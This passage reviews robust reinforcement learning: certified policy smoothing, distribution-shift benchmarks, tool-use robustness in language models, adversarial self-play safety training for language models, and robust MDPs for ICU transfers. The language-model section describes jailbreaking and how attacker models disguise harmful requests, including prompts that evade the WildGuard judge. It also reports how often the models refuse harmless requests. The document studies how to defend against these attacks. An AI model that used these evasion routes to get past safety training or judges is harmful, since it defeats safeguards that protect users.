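The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, so it holds after deployment only if the operator keeps adding the noise.

The floor holds only if the attack also stays within the stated norm. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white in each of 100 Pong frames takes a budget of 10, and changing all 7,056 pixels by 0.01 in the same frames takes 8.4. With σ = 0.1, B/σ is above 80 in both cases, which is far too high for a useful floor.

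Policy smoothing covers only false observations, not attacks that push the robot, make the ground slippery or corrupt the training data. Separate certificates exist for some of these attacks. For example, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the expected return when an attacker changes a limited amount of the training data.

Finally, the sampled episodes must come from the environment where the agent will work. The formula holds in any environment, but p can differ from one environment to another. If p is 0.95 in the simulator and 0.90 in the real environment, the certified probability at B/σ = 1 is 0.74 in the simulator but only 0.61 in the real environment.

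### Is the floor worth the noise?

Without an attack, adding noise makes a policy perform worse. Suppose a policy succeeds 99% of the time with σ = 0.1 and 85% with σ = 0.4. The table gives the certified success probabilities, ignoring sampling error.

| Attack budget B | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

An operator who expects a budget of 0.1 should choose the lower noise level, since it gives better results both with and without an attack. At a budget of 0.4, the higher noise level raises the floor from 0.05 to 0.51, but the policy succeeds in 14 fewer of every 100 attack-free episodes.

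Defenders of smoothing can reply that a modest floor with a proof is worth more than a high return that nobody has tested under attack. The one-goal Pong result supports them, because the smoothed agent's floor is above the undefended agent's return under attack. That return is an upper bound on the undefended agent's worst case, so, apart from sampling error, the smoothed agent has the better worst case at that budget, even if somebody later finds a stronger attack.

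A low certified floor doesn't prove that a policy is fragile, though. When Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents, the returns stayed well above the certified floors. The researchers couldn't tell whether the floors were too low or the attacks too weak. In the table, the policy with less noise might succeed most of the time at a budget of 0.4, despite its floor of 0.05.

The case for smoothing is strongest when episodes are short and an attacker can plausibly make small changes to the sensor readings.

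## Do robust agents hold up under shifts they were not trained for?

Most trained agents have no certificate, so researchers test them under distribution shifts, which are differences between the conditions an agent trained in and those it meets later, and measure how much performance they lose. In recent tests, robust methods did better on average than standard ones, but their advantage shrank as the shifts grew, and no method was best under every kind of shift.

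### Five things that can change

Researchers often call a method "robust to distribution shift" after testing one or two changes. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to make such claims precise. They list five parts of the interaction that can change, illustrated here with the delivery robot:

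- the starting state (the robot leaves from a different depot)
- the observations (mud covers the camera)
- the way the policy's choices become actions (a software fault turns "left" into "right")
- the environment's response (the short route floods)
- the reward (the customer pays less)

Each of the five parts can change between training and use, during use, or both. The data can change even when none of the parts does. For example, if the robot learns to prefer the long route, it sees different streets in the same town.

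An ordinary robust MDP covers only changes in how the environment responds, and its floor on return assumes a stated reward and starting distribution. Wibowo and colleagues argue that doing well under one kind of change doesn't establish robustness to other kinds. None of the published studies they mapped tested a change in the observations or in how the agent's choices become actions.

### A common test for 17 robust methods

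*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts 17 robust methods into one software library and reports tests under 273 perturbation configurations. Each configuration is a change or combination of changes, such as gravity at 80% of normal. Two of the 17 are "robust safe" methods, which are also designed to keep a cost within a limit.

The library includes the adversarial-force method of 2017 and ATLA, which trains a second network to falsify the agent's observations. RFQI learns from recorded data and uses a worst-case Bellman backup. The library also includes domain randomisation, which has no adversary. It draws new simulator settings, such as masses and frictions, for each training episode and aims for a high average return across them.

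Chen and colleagues group the shifts by six sources: dynamics, observations, actions, rewards or costs, latency, and "semantic" changes such as a moved goal or a different camera view. The first four correspond to parts of the taxonomy. Latency can affect observations or actions, and a semantic change can affect several parts at once. Their grouping has no separate category for the starting state.

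Nearly all the tests use a frozen policy, so the agent can't learn from the shift. Some shifts develop during an episode, as when a motor gradually loses 20% of its strength. Corrupted rewards wouldn't affect a frozen policy, so Chen and colleagues corrupt them during training and then test the agent in the normal environment.

They convert each average return R̄ to a score:

100 × (R̄ − R_min)/(R_max − R_min).

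Each task has two fixed reference returns. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a score of 0 corresponds to the return of a random policy and 100 to that of an expert. The standard tests use five training runs per method and 20 episodes per configuration. For the overall comparison, Chen and colleagues average over the configurations of each factor, then over factors, then over tasks.

### A lead that shrinks

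In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues test 14 robust and six standard methods on 220 configurations that each change one factor. They sort the configurations into four levels of severity. On the walking and running tasks, for example, gravity differs from normal by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the strongest. From the mildest level to the strongest, both groups' scores fall, and the robust methods' average lead shrinks from 10.3 points to 5.1.

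Some of this lead comes from the learning algorithms that the robust methods build on, so Chen and colleagues also compare each robust method with its base algorithm where a matching one exists.

| Type of robust method | Lead over all standard methods | Lead over own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, changed training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
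| Offline, altered or added data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generative model | 9.8 | 2.5 |

Online methods interact with a simulator during training, while offline methods learn from a fixed dataset. The 95% intervals for the last two figures in the right-hand column include zero, so those methods may add nothing to their base algorithm. Longer training is another possible explanation for the online gains, since ATLA trained for about five million steps, as in its original configuration, while its base algorithm, PPO, trained for two million.

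How far a shift takes an agent from its training conditions also depends on the method. On the walking and running tasks, domain randomisation varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training. The mildest test level is therefore at the edge of its training range, and the other three are outside it.

### Does a method's target predict its strengths?

Another set of tests evaluates online and offline methods separately on Hopper under 22 perturbations. Among the online methods, domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. ATLA-SA, a version of ATLA with memory and an extra penalty for unstable decisions, did best under changed observations and actions. Among the offline methods, the best performer varied with the source of the perturbation.

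Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's claimed target doesn't reliably predict where it does well. The two leading online methods won on their own targets, dynamics and observations. But they also led on delays and disturbed actions, which a designer couldn't have predicted from those targets, and other methods with the same targets did worse. All these results come from one simulated robot, so the ranking could differ on another.

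ATLA-SA may do well with disturbed actions because it trained on false observations. These led it to take wrong actions, so it practised recovering from states similar to those that disturbed actions cause. However, ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which could help it detect a persistent disturbance, and it trained for longer than PPO. The benchmark doesn't separate these explanations.

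### Several shifts at once

Chen and colleagues also combined shifts, using settings adapted from two robotics projects. They tested ATLA-SA and RORL, which they describe as the strongest online and offline robust methods. Both scored less than half of what they had scored in the unchanged environment.

On Hopper, the combination included altered friction, masses and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy actions and a delay of 8 or 16 milliseconds. The delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because the robot has to balance and falls over when it reacts late. So the combined score would have been below half even if the shifts hadn't made each other worse.

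The other task, Pusher, has a robot arm push an object to a goal. Moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter, and changing the dynamics lowered it more. The changes in dynamics were extreme, with the masses of the arm's parts ranging from 3% to 3,200% of normal and joint damping varying by a factor of 90,000. Failure under such conditions is weak evidence of how the agents would cope with several moderate changes.

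### Robots that finish the task but exceed the cost limit

In simulated tests, a Franka robot arm had to open a drawer under conditions outside the training ranges, such as unusual friction or longer delays. A policy trained with domain randomisation and one trained with SPiDR, one of the two robust safe methods, tied for the best success rate, 99.6%. The SPiDR policy kept a cost related to the arm's joint limits within budget in 84% of episodes, while the domain-randomised policy never did.

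SPiDR also trains with domain randomisation, so randomisation does not explain its lower cost. It estimates how uncertain the safety outcome is and adds a penalty for that uncertainty to the cost. The domain-randomised policy had no cost constraint during training, so nothing in its training favoured protecting the joints. The reward left out harm to the joints, and a floor on the policy's success rate would not have revealed it.

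On a walking task with the Unitree G1 humanoid, a high return also didn't mean that a policy could handle delayed actions. The two policies with the highest returns kept the robot upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes with delays.

Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They had fine-tuned it on demonstrations of inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the largest shifts tested, it kept 95% of its nominal performance under changed gravity but only 33% under image blur. Brightening changed the images about seven times as much as blurring, yet had almost no effect on performance. A family of shifts defined by how much the pixels change could therefore exclude a harmless shift and include a very damaging one.

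The score for this task measures how closely the robot follows a recorded demonstration, not whether it inserts the battery. The test also used one model that was not specifically trained for robustness, so it shows which shifts are dangerous but not how well a robust method would handle them.

### How wide should the training range be?

Domain randomisation and the robust objective can lead to different policies even when they use the same environments. Suppose the delivery robot trains with failure probabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 0.2 on the short route and from 0 to 0.05 on the long one. The short route returns 7 on average and the long one 5.35, so the robot learns to take the short route, although the long one has the higher floor (4.7 against 4).

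If the designer widens the short route's range to 0–0.4, that route's average return falls to 4 and the robot switches to the long route. If the designer widens both ranges to 0–0.4, the long route averages only 0.8 and the robot switches back to the short one. So a wider training range doesn't always raise the worst-case return in the original family.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of randomisation width on 18 simulated control tasks. It compared PPO with SAC, which reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. Each algorithm trained without randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges. The narrowest range varied masses by up to 15%, and the widest varied them from 50% to 180% of normal. Damping, motor strength,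 friction and length also varied.

The frozen policies then ran in 15 environments close to normal and 15 shifted ones. The shifted environments had masses 15–30% above or below normal, outside the narrowest range but inside the two widest.

Randomisation often helped, and none of the three algorithms consistently benefited more than the others. But the two widest ranges did not consistently beat the narrower ones, even though they covered every shifted environment. On a task where a robot finger must spin an object, the narrowest range did well in the shifted environments despite covering none of them. Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wide range makes the learning problem harder and gives the agent less experience of each part of the range.

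If so, longer training might recover some of the loss. Simulation often takes little compute, and PPO with 2,048 parallel simulators often reached good performance in less time than the other two, although it needed more steps. The transfer results come only from the best of several training runs, so a designer with a single run should expect worse.

### Training that helps with an unseen kind of failure

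Domain randomisation also works outside robotics. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested language models that answer requests by calling software tools. They took 199 requests and applied 22 kinds of perturbation, each based on a reported software fault or a documented weakness. Across 21 models, typos and rephrasings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and duplicate or similar tools usually lowered it by 10–20 points. Errors while a tool was running lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40.

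Zhou and colleagues call the misleading names and descriptions "reward" perturbations because they concern a tool's advertised cost or speed. In Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy, they would mostly be changes in observations, since they alter the text the model reads.

Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model on 16 of the 22 kinds. They left out the six kinds of runtime error, such as a timeout or a rate limit. In the tests for these errors, the model's first tool call returns an error message, and the score depends on what the model does next.

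| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy after a runtime error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.608 | 0.371 | 0.237 |
| Imitation of clean examples | 0.598 | 0.021 | 0.577 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean requests | 0.638 | 0.323 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning, perturbed requests | 0.643 | 0.412 | 0.231 |

Training on perturbed requests left a gap between accuracy with and without runtime errors that was about 27% smaller than after training on clean requests, even though the perturbed training included no runtime errors. But the original model's gap was almost as small. Clean training had made the model worse at recovering from errors, and perturbed training avoided this. Perturbed training also raised accuracy after an error by about 4 points over the original model, roughly the same as its gain without perturbations.

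Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model trying again more often. Of 1,194 error tests, the clean-trained model failed 808, and in 380 of those it made no second call. The model trained on perturbed requests failed 702, and in about 240 of those it made no second call. It therefore gave up about 140 fewer times, while making about 34 more wrong calls. These counts fit the explanation, though the experiment doesn't isolate retrying from the other effects of training.

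The benchmark may overstate how useful persistence is in practice. The error normally occurs only once, so the next correct call gets full credit, even after a message that the login details are invalid, when repeating the call would usually fail outside the benchmark. When the same timeout could occur up to three times, recovery fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

A separate experiment measured transfer to misleading tool names and descriptions. Accuracy on these was 18.8% after clean training and 23.0% after training on typos, rephrasings and duplicate tools. It rose to 30.3% with a training set of the same size that also contained misleading descriptions. Training on the other perturbations alone thus gave a little over a third of this improvement over clean training.

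The results suggest that robustness carries over when the old and new shifts call for the same behaviour. The delivery robot that always takes the long route avoids trouble on the short one, whatever the cause. Similarly, a model that learns to keep trying with confusing tools may also keep trying after a timeout, but it won't be any better at handling a failure that calls for stopping or asking for new login details.

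### Why these results don't test a floor

A floor applies to each environment in a family separately, while the main scores in these benchmarks are averages over environments. If an agent scores 70 in 219 configurations and 0 in the remaining one, its average is still 69.7, so a high average can't confirm a floor. An average below the floor shows that at least one environment falls short, but this disproves the floor only if all the environments averaged belong to the family.

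Most of the methods also have no computed floor to test. RFQI comes closest, because it uses a total-variation set with a radius of 0.3 or 0.5. But its values are neural-network estimates, and the gravity tests fall outside its set. In a deterministic simulator, a small change in gravity moves the next state to a slightly different point. Two distributions that each put all their probability on a different point have a total-variation distance of 1, the maximum, however close the points are. So if RFQI fails when gravity changes by 10%, that doesn't contradict the worst case it was designed for.

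### What a test of a floor would require

A test of a floor has to start from a precise claim and look for an environment that breaks it:

1. Before testing, state the frozen policy, the family, the reward, the discount factor, the starting distribution and the floor. Also state what the adversary can see and when it can act.
2. Check that every test environment belongs to the family.
3. Search for the environment where this policy has the lowest expected return, using trained attackers as well as a grid of settings.
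4. Run new episodes in the worst environment found, and compute a confidence interval for the mean return.
5. Reject the floor if the whole interval lies below it.

New episodes are necessary because the lowest of many noisy estimates is probably too low. If 220 environments all had a true mean equal to the floor, the lowest estimate would typically be almost three standard errors below it. The test must also keep training runs separate, since each run produces a different policy with its own worst case.

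Twenty episodes are often too few to estimate mean return precisely. For the delivery robot on the long route, with a 5% chance of failure, the 95% interval after 20 deliveries is roughly the mean return plus or minus 2.5 points. About a third of such samples would contain no failures. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.5 points takes about 500 deliveries.

A search for violations gives an upper bound on the worst-case return even when it finds none, but it can't replace the proof. If the floor is 4.7 and the agent's mean return in the worst environment found is 4.8, a better proof could raise the floor by at most 0.1, apart from sampling error.

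## Does the equilibrium argument protect language models from unknown attacks?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways to reword those requests so that a model complies. Developers usually respond by collecting successful attacks, or "jailbreaks", and training the model to refuse them, but this may not help with the next one. Some researchers now train an attacking model and a defending model against each other instead. They argue that at the equilibrium of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. If that were true of a trained model, it would have a floor even against attacks nobody had specified.

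### The self-play theorem

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one language model to play both sides. Their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

1. The attacker gets a seed request and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request, or to make a harmless one look suspicious.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and responds to it.
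3. A classifier called WildGuard judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
4. The defender earns reward for harmless responses, and for refusing harmful prompts while answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the negative of this reward.

The harmless seeds stop the defender from winning by refusing everything.

The theorem uses simplified rewards. An unsafe response earns the defender −1, a safe one earns between 0 and 1, and a plain refusal earns 0. Let v be the value of the game. The argument has three steps:

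- The defender can refuse every prompt and earn 0, so v ≥ 0.
- At equilibrium, the attacker can't lower the defender's expected reward by changing strategy, for example by sending one particular prompt every time.
- The defender's expected reward is therefore at least v, and so at least 0, on every prompt.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the response to any prompt is safe. But a program that refuses everything also has a floor of 0, without any training. The equilibrium defender may be more useful than that program, but the theorem doesn't show that it is safer.

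### Safe on average or in every response?

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object in *MAGIC* that this theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. Suppose the attacker always sends a harmful prompt where refusing is the best response, so v = 0. On a second prompt, a good answer earns 1 and an unsafe answer earns −1. A defender that gives each answer half the time averages 0 on the second prompt, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium, even though half the responses to the second prompt are unsafe.

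MAGIC, which trains the attacker and defender as separate models, relies on subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept that requires the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Wen and colleagues prove that every response such a defender could give is safe. A policy that sometimes gives a lower-scoring response lowers its average score, so an optimal policy gives only top-scoring responses. A refusal scores at least 0, so the top-scoring responses do too.

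The proof assumes that every prompt has a safe fallback and that some response attains the highest possible reward. It depends most on a third assumption, that the defender is optimal on every prompt. The proof does not use the attacker's strategy. In training, however, the defender gets rewards only on prompts that the attacker sends, so its behaviour on other prompts depends on how well it generalises.

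A language model that samples its words in the standard way gives every possible response some probability, however small, so it can approach this equilibrium but never reach it. With MAGIC's rewards of ±1 for harm and ±0.5 for refusal, an unsafe response always scores at least 2 points below the best one. If the defender's average reward on a prompt is within ε of the best possible, at most ε/2 of its responses are unsafe. For example, a shortfall of 0.1 could mean that 5% are unsafe.

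The objection is weaker against the rewards that Self-RedTeam uses in training. Under these rewards, the defender can earn the maximum on every prompt by refusing if WildGuard classifies the prompt as harmful and giving a harmless answer otherwise, so the value of the game is that maximum. A defender that averages the maximum on every prompt never gives an unsafe response.

### Did training reach an equilibrium?

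Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training converges to one. Adversarial training often cycles or stalls, and in Self-RedTeam the two players also share a network. When that network was Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused to write an attack about 25% of the time, apparently because the original model's tendency to refuse carried over. An attacker that refuses isn't playing a best response. Qwen2.5 models almost never refused.

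During training, nearly all of the defender's responses became harmless, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it was approaching the equilibrium. But this measures the defender only against its own attacker. On WildJailbreak, a fixed set of disguised harmful requests, the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful responses to 48.9% of the requests. Either training stopped well short of the equilibrium or many of those requests were outside the attacker's range, and in both cases the theorem doesn't protect the model.

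Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training against each other and report that the game gradually settled into an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no opponent should do better against the defender than the attacker it trained with. On 600 harmful requests, MAGIC's attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time against its own defender, while an untrained attacker succeeded 10.5%. On a different set of requests, an automated attack called AutoDAN-turbo succeeded 54.7% of the time. AutoDAN-turbo has more options than an attacker that rewrites each request once, because it makes many attempts per request, but real attackers can also try many times.

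### Prompts that the attacker avoids

The proof assumes the attacker can send the same prompt every time. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker also gets a bonus if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, harmful or harmless, and a penalty otherwise. An attacker that sent one harmful prompt for every seed would receive that penalty on all the harmless seeds. Treating each seed separately repairs the proof, but the repaired proof covers only faithful rewrites of the seeds used in training.

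Nothing in the defender's reward offsets the bonus and penalty, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum. Each player also gets a reward for following the required output format, which is not offset either. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as soft constraints on the players. As the penalties grow, the game approaches a zero-sum game in which the players must obey the constraints.

But these terms also leave gaps in the defence because they discourage the attacker from sending some prompts, much as a penalty kept the delivery robot's adversary from disturbing the long route. If the defender earns v on the prompts the attacker sends, and switching to another prompt would lower the attacker's reward by c through lost bonuses and added penalties, the defender is guaranteed only v − c on that other prompt. With the theorem's simplified rewards, v = 0 and c = 1, the defender could respond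 unsafely to that prompt every time. The prompts that lower the attacker's reward most include harmful requests disguised so well that WildGuard labels them harmless. A real attacker doesn't lose any reward by sending them. Self-RedTeam also penalises the defender for refusing these prompts.

Liu and colleagues also forbid the defender from refusing harmless requests, but their proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. The proof could instead use a defender that gives safe answers to harmless requests, if the defender can tell them from harmful ones.

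### How much depends on the judge?

In these theorems, a response is "safe" if the reward model gives it a non-negative score. If the reward model misses a kind of harm, the defender can cause that harm and still be at equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that their gains aren't an artefact of the judge. They trained a second defender with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and its scores under WildGuard were mostly better than the first defender's. Attack success also fell in tests that used other judges.

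The size of the improvement can still depend heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, without disguising them. Before training, the attack success rate was about 25% with either Qwen3Guard or GPT-4o as the judge. After MAGIC training with Qwen3Guard as the judge, the rate was 1.9% when measured with Qwen3Guard and 13.4% when measured with GPT-4o. They attribute such differences to GPT-4o's finer scoring scale.

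Fitting to the training judge can't fully explain the gap, because a Self-RedTeam model trained with WildGuard showed a similar one, with 4.7% according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4% according to GPT-4o. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard may make some of the same mistakes, however, and the two tests also differed in other details.

### A game that isn't zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that safety training shouldn't be a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. They expect this easy win to draw the attacker away from the attacks that matter.

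In the AdvGame method, the attacker gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The attacker and defender are separate models, and a judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one.

Because the game isn't zero-sum, the argument that no prompt can push the defender below v no longer applies, and Paulus and colleagues don't claim a safety theorem. They do derive a unique equilibrium for an idealised version where each policy is a table of probabilities. It includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the best policy for the defender gives each response a probability proportional to

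(original probability) × exp(reward/β), with β = 0.1 in the experiments.

Even an exact equilibrium is safe only where the judge is reliable. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the original model gives the unsafe one 90% of the time. If the judge prefers the safe response in 75% of comparisons, the equilibrium defender gives the unsafe one 0.015% of the time. If the judge prefers it in 60% of comparisons, the defender gives the unsafe one 13.5% of the time.

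As in MAGIC, the defender's ideal response to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy, which affects only the prompts the defender trains on.

### What the tests found

Self-RedTeam trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. MAGIC trained three models and AdvGame trained two. All three papers included Qwen2.5-7B, and the table shows the results each paper reported for that model before and after training, in per cent.

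| Test | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed attacks (WildJailbreak) | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 69.6 → 8.5 |
| Success of an adaptive attack (PAIR) | 30.5 → 18.5 | 44.4 → 25.3 | 45.0 → 7.2 |
| Success of attacks over several turns (X-Teaming) | 88.0 → 80.0 | 94.9 → 85.4 | not reported |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 99.2 → 97.9 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 100 → 94.4 |
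| Win rate for general helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2) | 33.4 → 34.9 | 33.7 → 33.2 | 29.9 → 27.6 |

The teams used different judges and attack settings, so changes within each column are more informative than comparisons between columns. An adaptive attack adjusts to the model's replies. All three methods made the model safer with little loss of usefulness, but attacks over several turns still succeeded at least 80% of the time where the developers tested them.

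Some other models lost more helpfulness. AdvGame lowered the success of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. MAGIC lowered attack success on Qwen2.5-14B from 58.3% to 7.6%, while the model's win rate for helpfulness fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. Self-RedTeam lowered attack success on Llama 3.1 8B from 67.5% to 21.4%, and the win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

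### Testing a rival's defender

The two other teams also attacked the published Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B, using attackers it hadn't trained against. Liu and colleagues had found that Self-RedTeam training cut PAIR's success rate by 39%. Wen and colleagues measured a 28% cut, and Paulus and colleagues measured a 17% cut, from 45.0% to 37.2%. AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 40.9% of requests against the Self-RedTeam version, compared with 55.6% against the original model.

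In multi-turn conversations, Wen and colleagues found almost no change in the share of individual attempts that succeeded (50.7% before training and 50.4% after). Both teams were promoting competing methods, so their results warrant some caution, although they found improvements on most tests. The figures for MAGIC and AdvGame against adaptive attacks come from their own developers.

AdvGame-trained models can also be more vulnerable to attacks outside the family used in training. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame for attacks in readable language, but the GCG attack can produce unreadable text. The AdvGame version of Qwen2.5-7B failed on 25.3% of requests under GCG, compared with 7.2% under PAIR. The Self-RedTeam version did slightly better against GCG, failing on 23.4%.

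### How much of the improvement does the theorem explain?

If the equilibrium argument explained the improvement, training against an attacker that can't adapt should work much worse than training against one that can. Each team ran a version of this comparison on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks.

| Method | Original model | Fixed attacks or attacker | Attacker also learns |
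|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

Training without an adapting attacker gave about 80% of Self-RedTeam's improvement on this test and 87% of AdvGame's. MAGIC's defender was safer on this test when trained against a fixed attacker, but it also refused more harmless requests. Training against a learning attacker made the defender more useful, which MAGIC's safety theorem doesn't predict.

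Training against an adapting attacker can make more of a difference in other settings. Both Self-RedTeam figures include extra training on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model helpful. Without that extra training, attack success was 59.4% after training on fixed attacks and 31.8% after self-play, though the win rate for helpfulness fell from 33.4% to about 21–23% with either method.

Variety in the training prompts could explain much of this advantage. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. A defender that trains on more varied attacks should generalise better, whether or not the game is near an equilibrium.

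In AdvGame, two other design choices affected attack success more than training the attacker did. Keeping the attacker fixed raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5% to 16.6%. Replacing the pairwise judge with one that scores each response separately raised it to 30.8%. Generating training examples with only the latest versions of the models, instead of a running average of recent versions, raised it to 49.5%.

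The theorem gives a reason to try training against an adaptive attacker, but it doesn't explain the size of any of these improvements. It describes a defender at equilibrium and implies nothing about how safe a model becomes before training reaches that point. The evidence that these models are safer comes from the attack tests, which don't guarantee a minimum level of safety.

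## How are robust MDP results used in practice?

Robust MDP results have three main uses. Planners choose a policy by its worst-case return and compute its floor. Engineers check an existing system against a range of transition probabilities. Developers use the idea of a worst-case opponent to make trained agents more cautious, usually without computing a floor.

### When to move a patient to intensive care

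Ward patients who deteriorate suddenly and need an unplanned transfer to intensive care tend to do worse than patients admitted there directly. A hospital could move high-risk patients earlier, but intensive care has few beds. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) studied this choice in *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*, using records of 296,381 stays at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California, of which 174,632 remained after exclusions.

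The MDP models a single patient. Every six hours, the hospital updates a score that estimates the patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. The model groups these scores into ten severity levels, and at each update the hospital either transfers the patient to intensive care or waits. A patient who isn't transferred may move to another level, recover and go home, die, or "crash" and need an emergency transfer. The model accounts for the shortage of beds by giving a higher reward for recovery without intensive care than for recovery with it.

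Under fairly mild conditions, the best policy is a threshold policy, which transfers every patient at or above a certain level. In this model a transfer is worth the same at every level, while waiting is worth less the sicker the patient is, so if transferring is better at one level, it is also better at all higher levels. The robust policy is also a threshold policy if the conditions hold for every member of the uncertainty set. That leaves only 11 policies to compare, and hospital staff can easily follow any of them.

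Grand-Clément and colleagues built three uncertainty sets from 95% confidence intervals for the transition probabilities. One is (s,a)-rectangular and contains every model within the intervals. The other two are factor-based, because common causes such as genetics may affect patients at every level. The nominal policy transfers patients at level 6 and above, while the robust policy starts at level 5 for all three sets. In a simulated hospital, lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 raises the share of patients transferred early from 10.2% to 27.1%.

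The paper proves that the robust threshold is never above the nominal one, and it advises hospitals to transfer slightly more patients when the probabilities are uncertain. This advice depends on the uncertainty sets, which cover only what happens on the ward. The model treats the death rate after an early transfer as exactly known, at 0.09%, compared with 48% after a crash, so the adversary can make waiting worse but not transferring. If the benefit of an early transfer were also uncertain, the robust policy might transfer fewer patients than the nominal one.

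### From one patient to the whole hospital

A floor on one patient's reward means little to a hospital manager, so for each threshold, Grand-Clément and colleagues simulated the whole hospital using the transition probabilities that were worst for a single patient.

| Transition probabilities | Relative change in hospital mortality |
|---|---|
| 20 random draws from the confidence intervals | 3.8% on average, 8.8% at most |
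| Worst case in the smaller factor-based set | 18–23% higher |
| Worst case in either of the other sets | 40–50% higher |

Random errors in 130 probabilities mostly cancel out, so the hospital looks stable under random draws. In the rectangular set, an adversary makes the errors add up by lowering the chance of recovery and raising the chance of death at every level at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues think such a coordinated error is unlikely and prefer the factor-based sets.

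But of the three sets, only the rectangular one lies entirely within the confidence intervals. For the level-5 threshold, the worst case in the smaller factor-based set has 5 of the 130 probabilities slightly outside their intervals. The worst case in the larger one has 20 outside, including one that is about five times as far from its estimate as its interval allows. The 18–23% is also not a proven upper limit on the increase in mortality, because the probabilities in that test minimise one patient's reward, and other probabilities in the same set might be worse for the hospital as a whole.

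Which policy is cautious depends on the outcome the hospital is trying to protect. The simulation also includes a case where planning for the worst means transferring fewer patients. Suppose a hospital wants to keep average intensive care occupancy below 72%. Under the nominal model, it would choose the level-5 threshold, but occupancy would be 74.0% in the worst case of the smaller factor-based set. If it planned for that set, it would choose level 6, where worst-case occupancy is 71.9%.

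The study estimated its model from real records but tested the policies only in simulation, and it reports no deployment. In a real hospital, an alert may lead to further tests or closer monitoring instead of an immediate transfer.

### Two uncertainty sets for the same treatment

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give a smaller healthcare example that shows how much the choice of uncertainty set matters. It uses assumed probabilities rather than patient records. The patient is either dead or in one of five health states, and a doctor prescribes a low, medium or high dose of a drug. While the patient is alive, the reward per period is 10 for a low dose, 8 for a medium dose and 6 for a high dose, which favours less invasive treatment. The discount factor is 0.95, and returns are scaled so that the nominal policy earns 100 under the nominal model.

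The paper compares an s-rectangular set with a factor-based one. In the results below, each probability in the first set may deviate from its estimate by at most 0.09, and the same limit applies to each entry of the factors in the second.

| Policy | Nominal return | Worst case, s-rectangular set | Worst case, factor-based set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 | 31.51 | 35.63 |
| Robust for the s-rectangular set | 89.56 | 38.69 | – |
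| Robust for the factor-based set | 92.92 | – | 36.56 |

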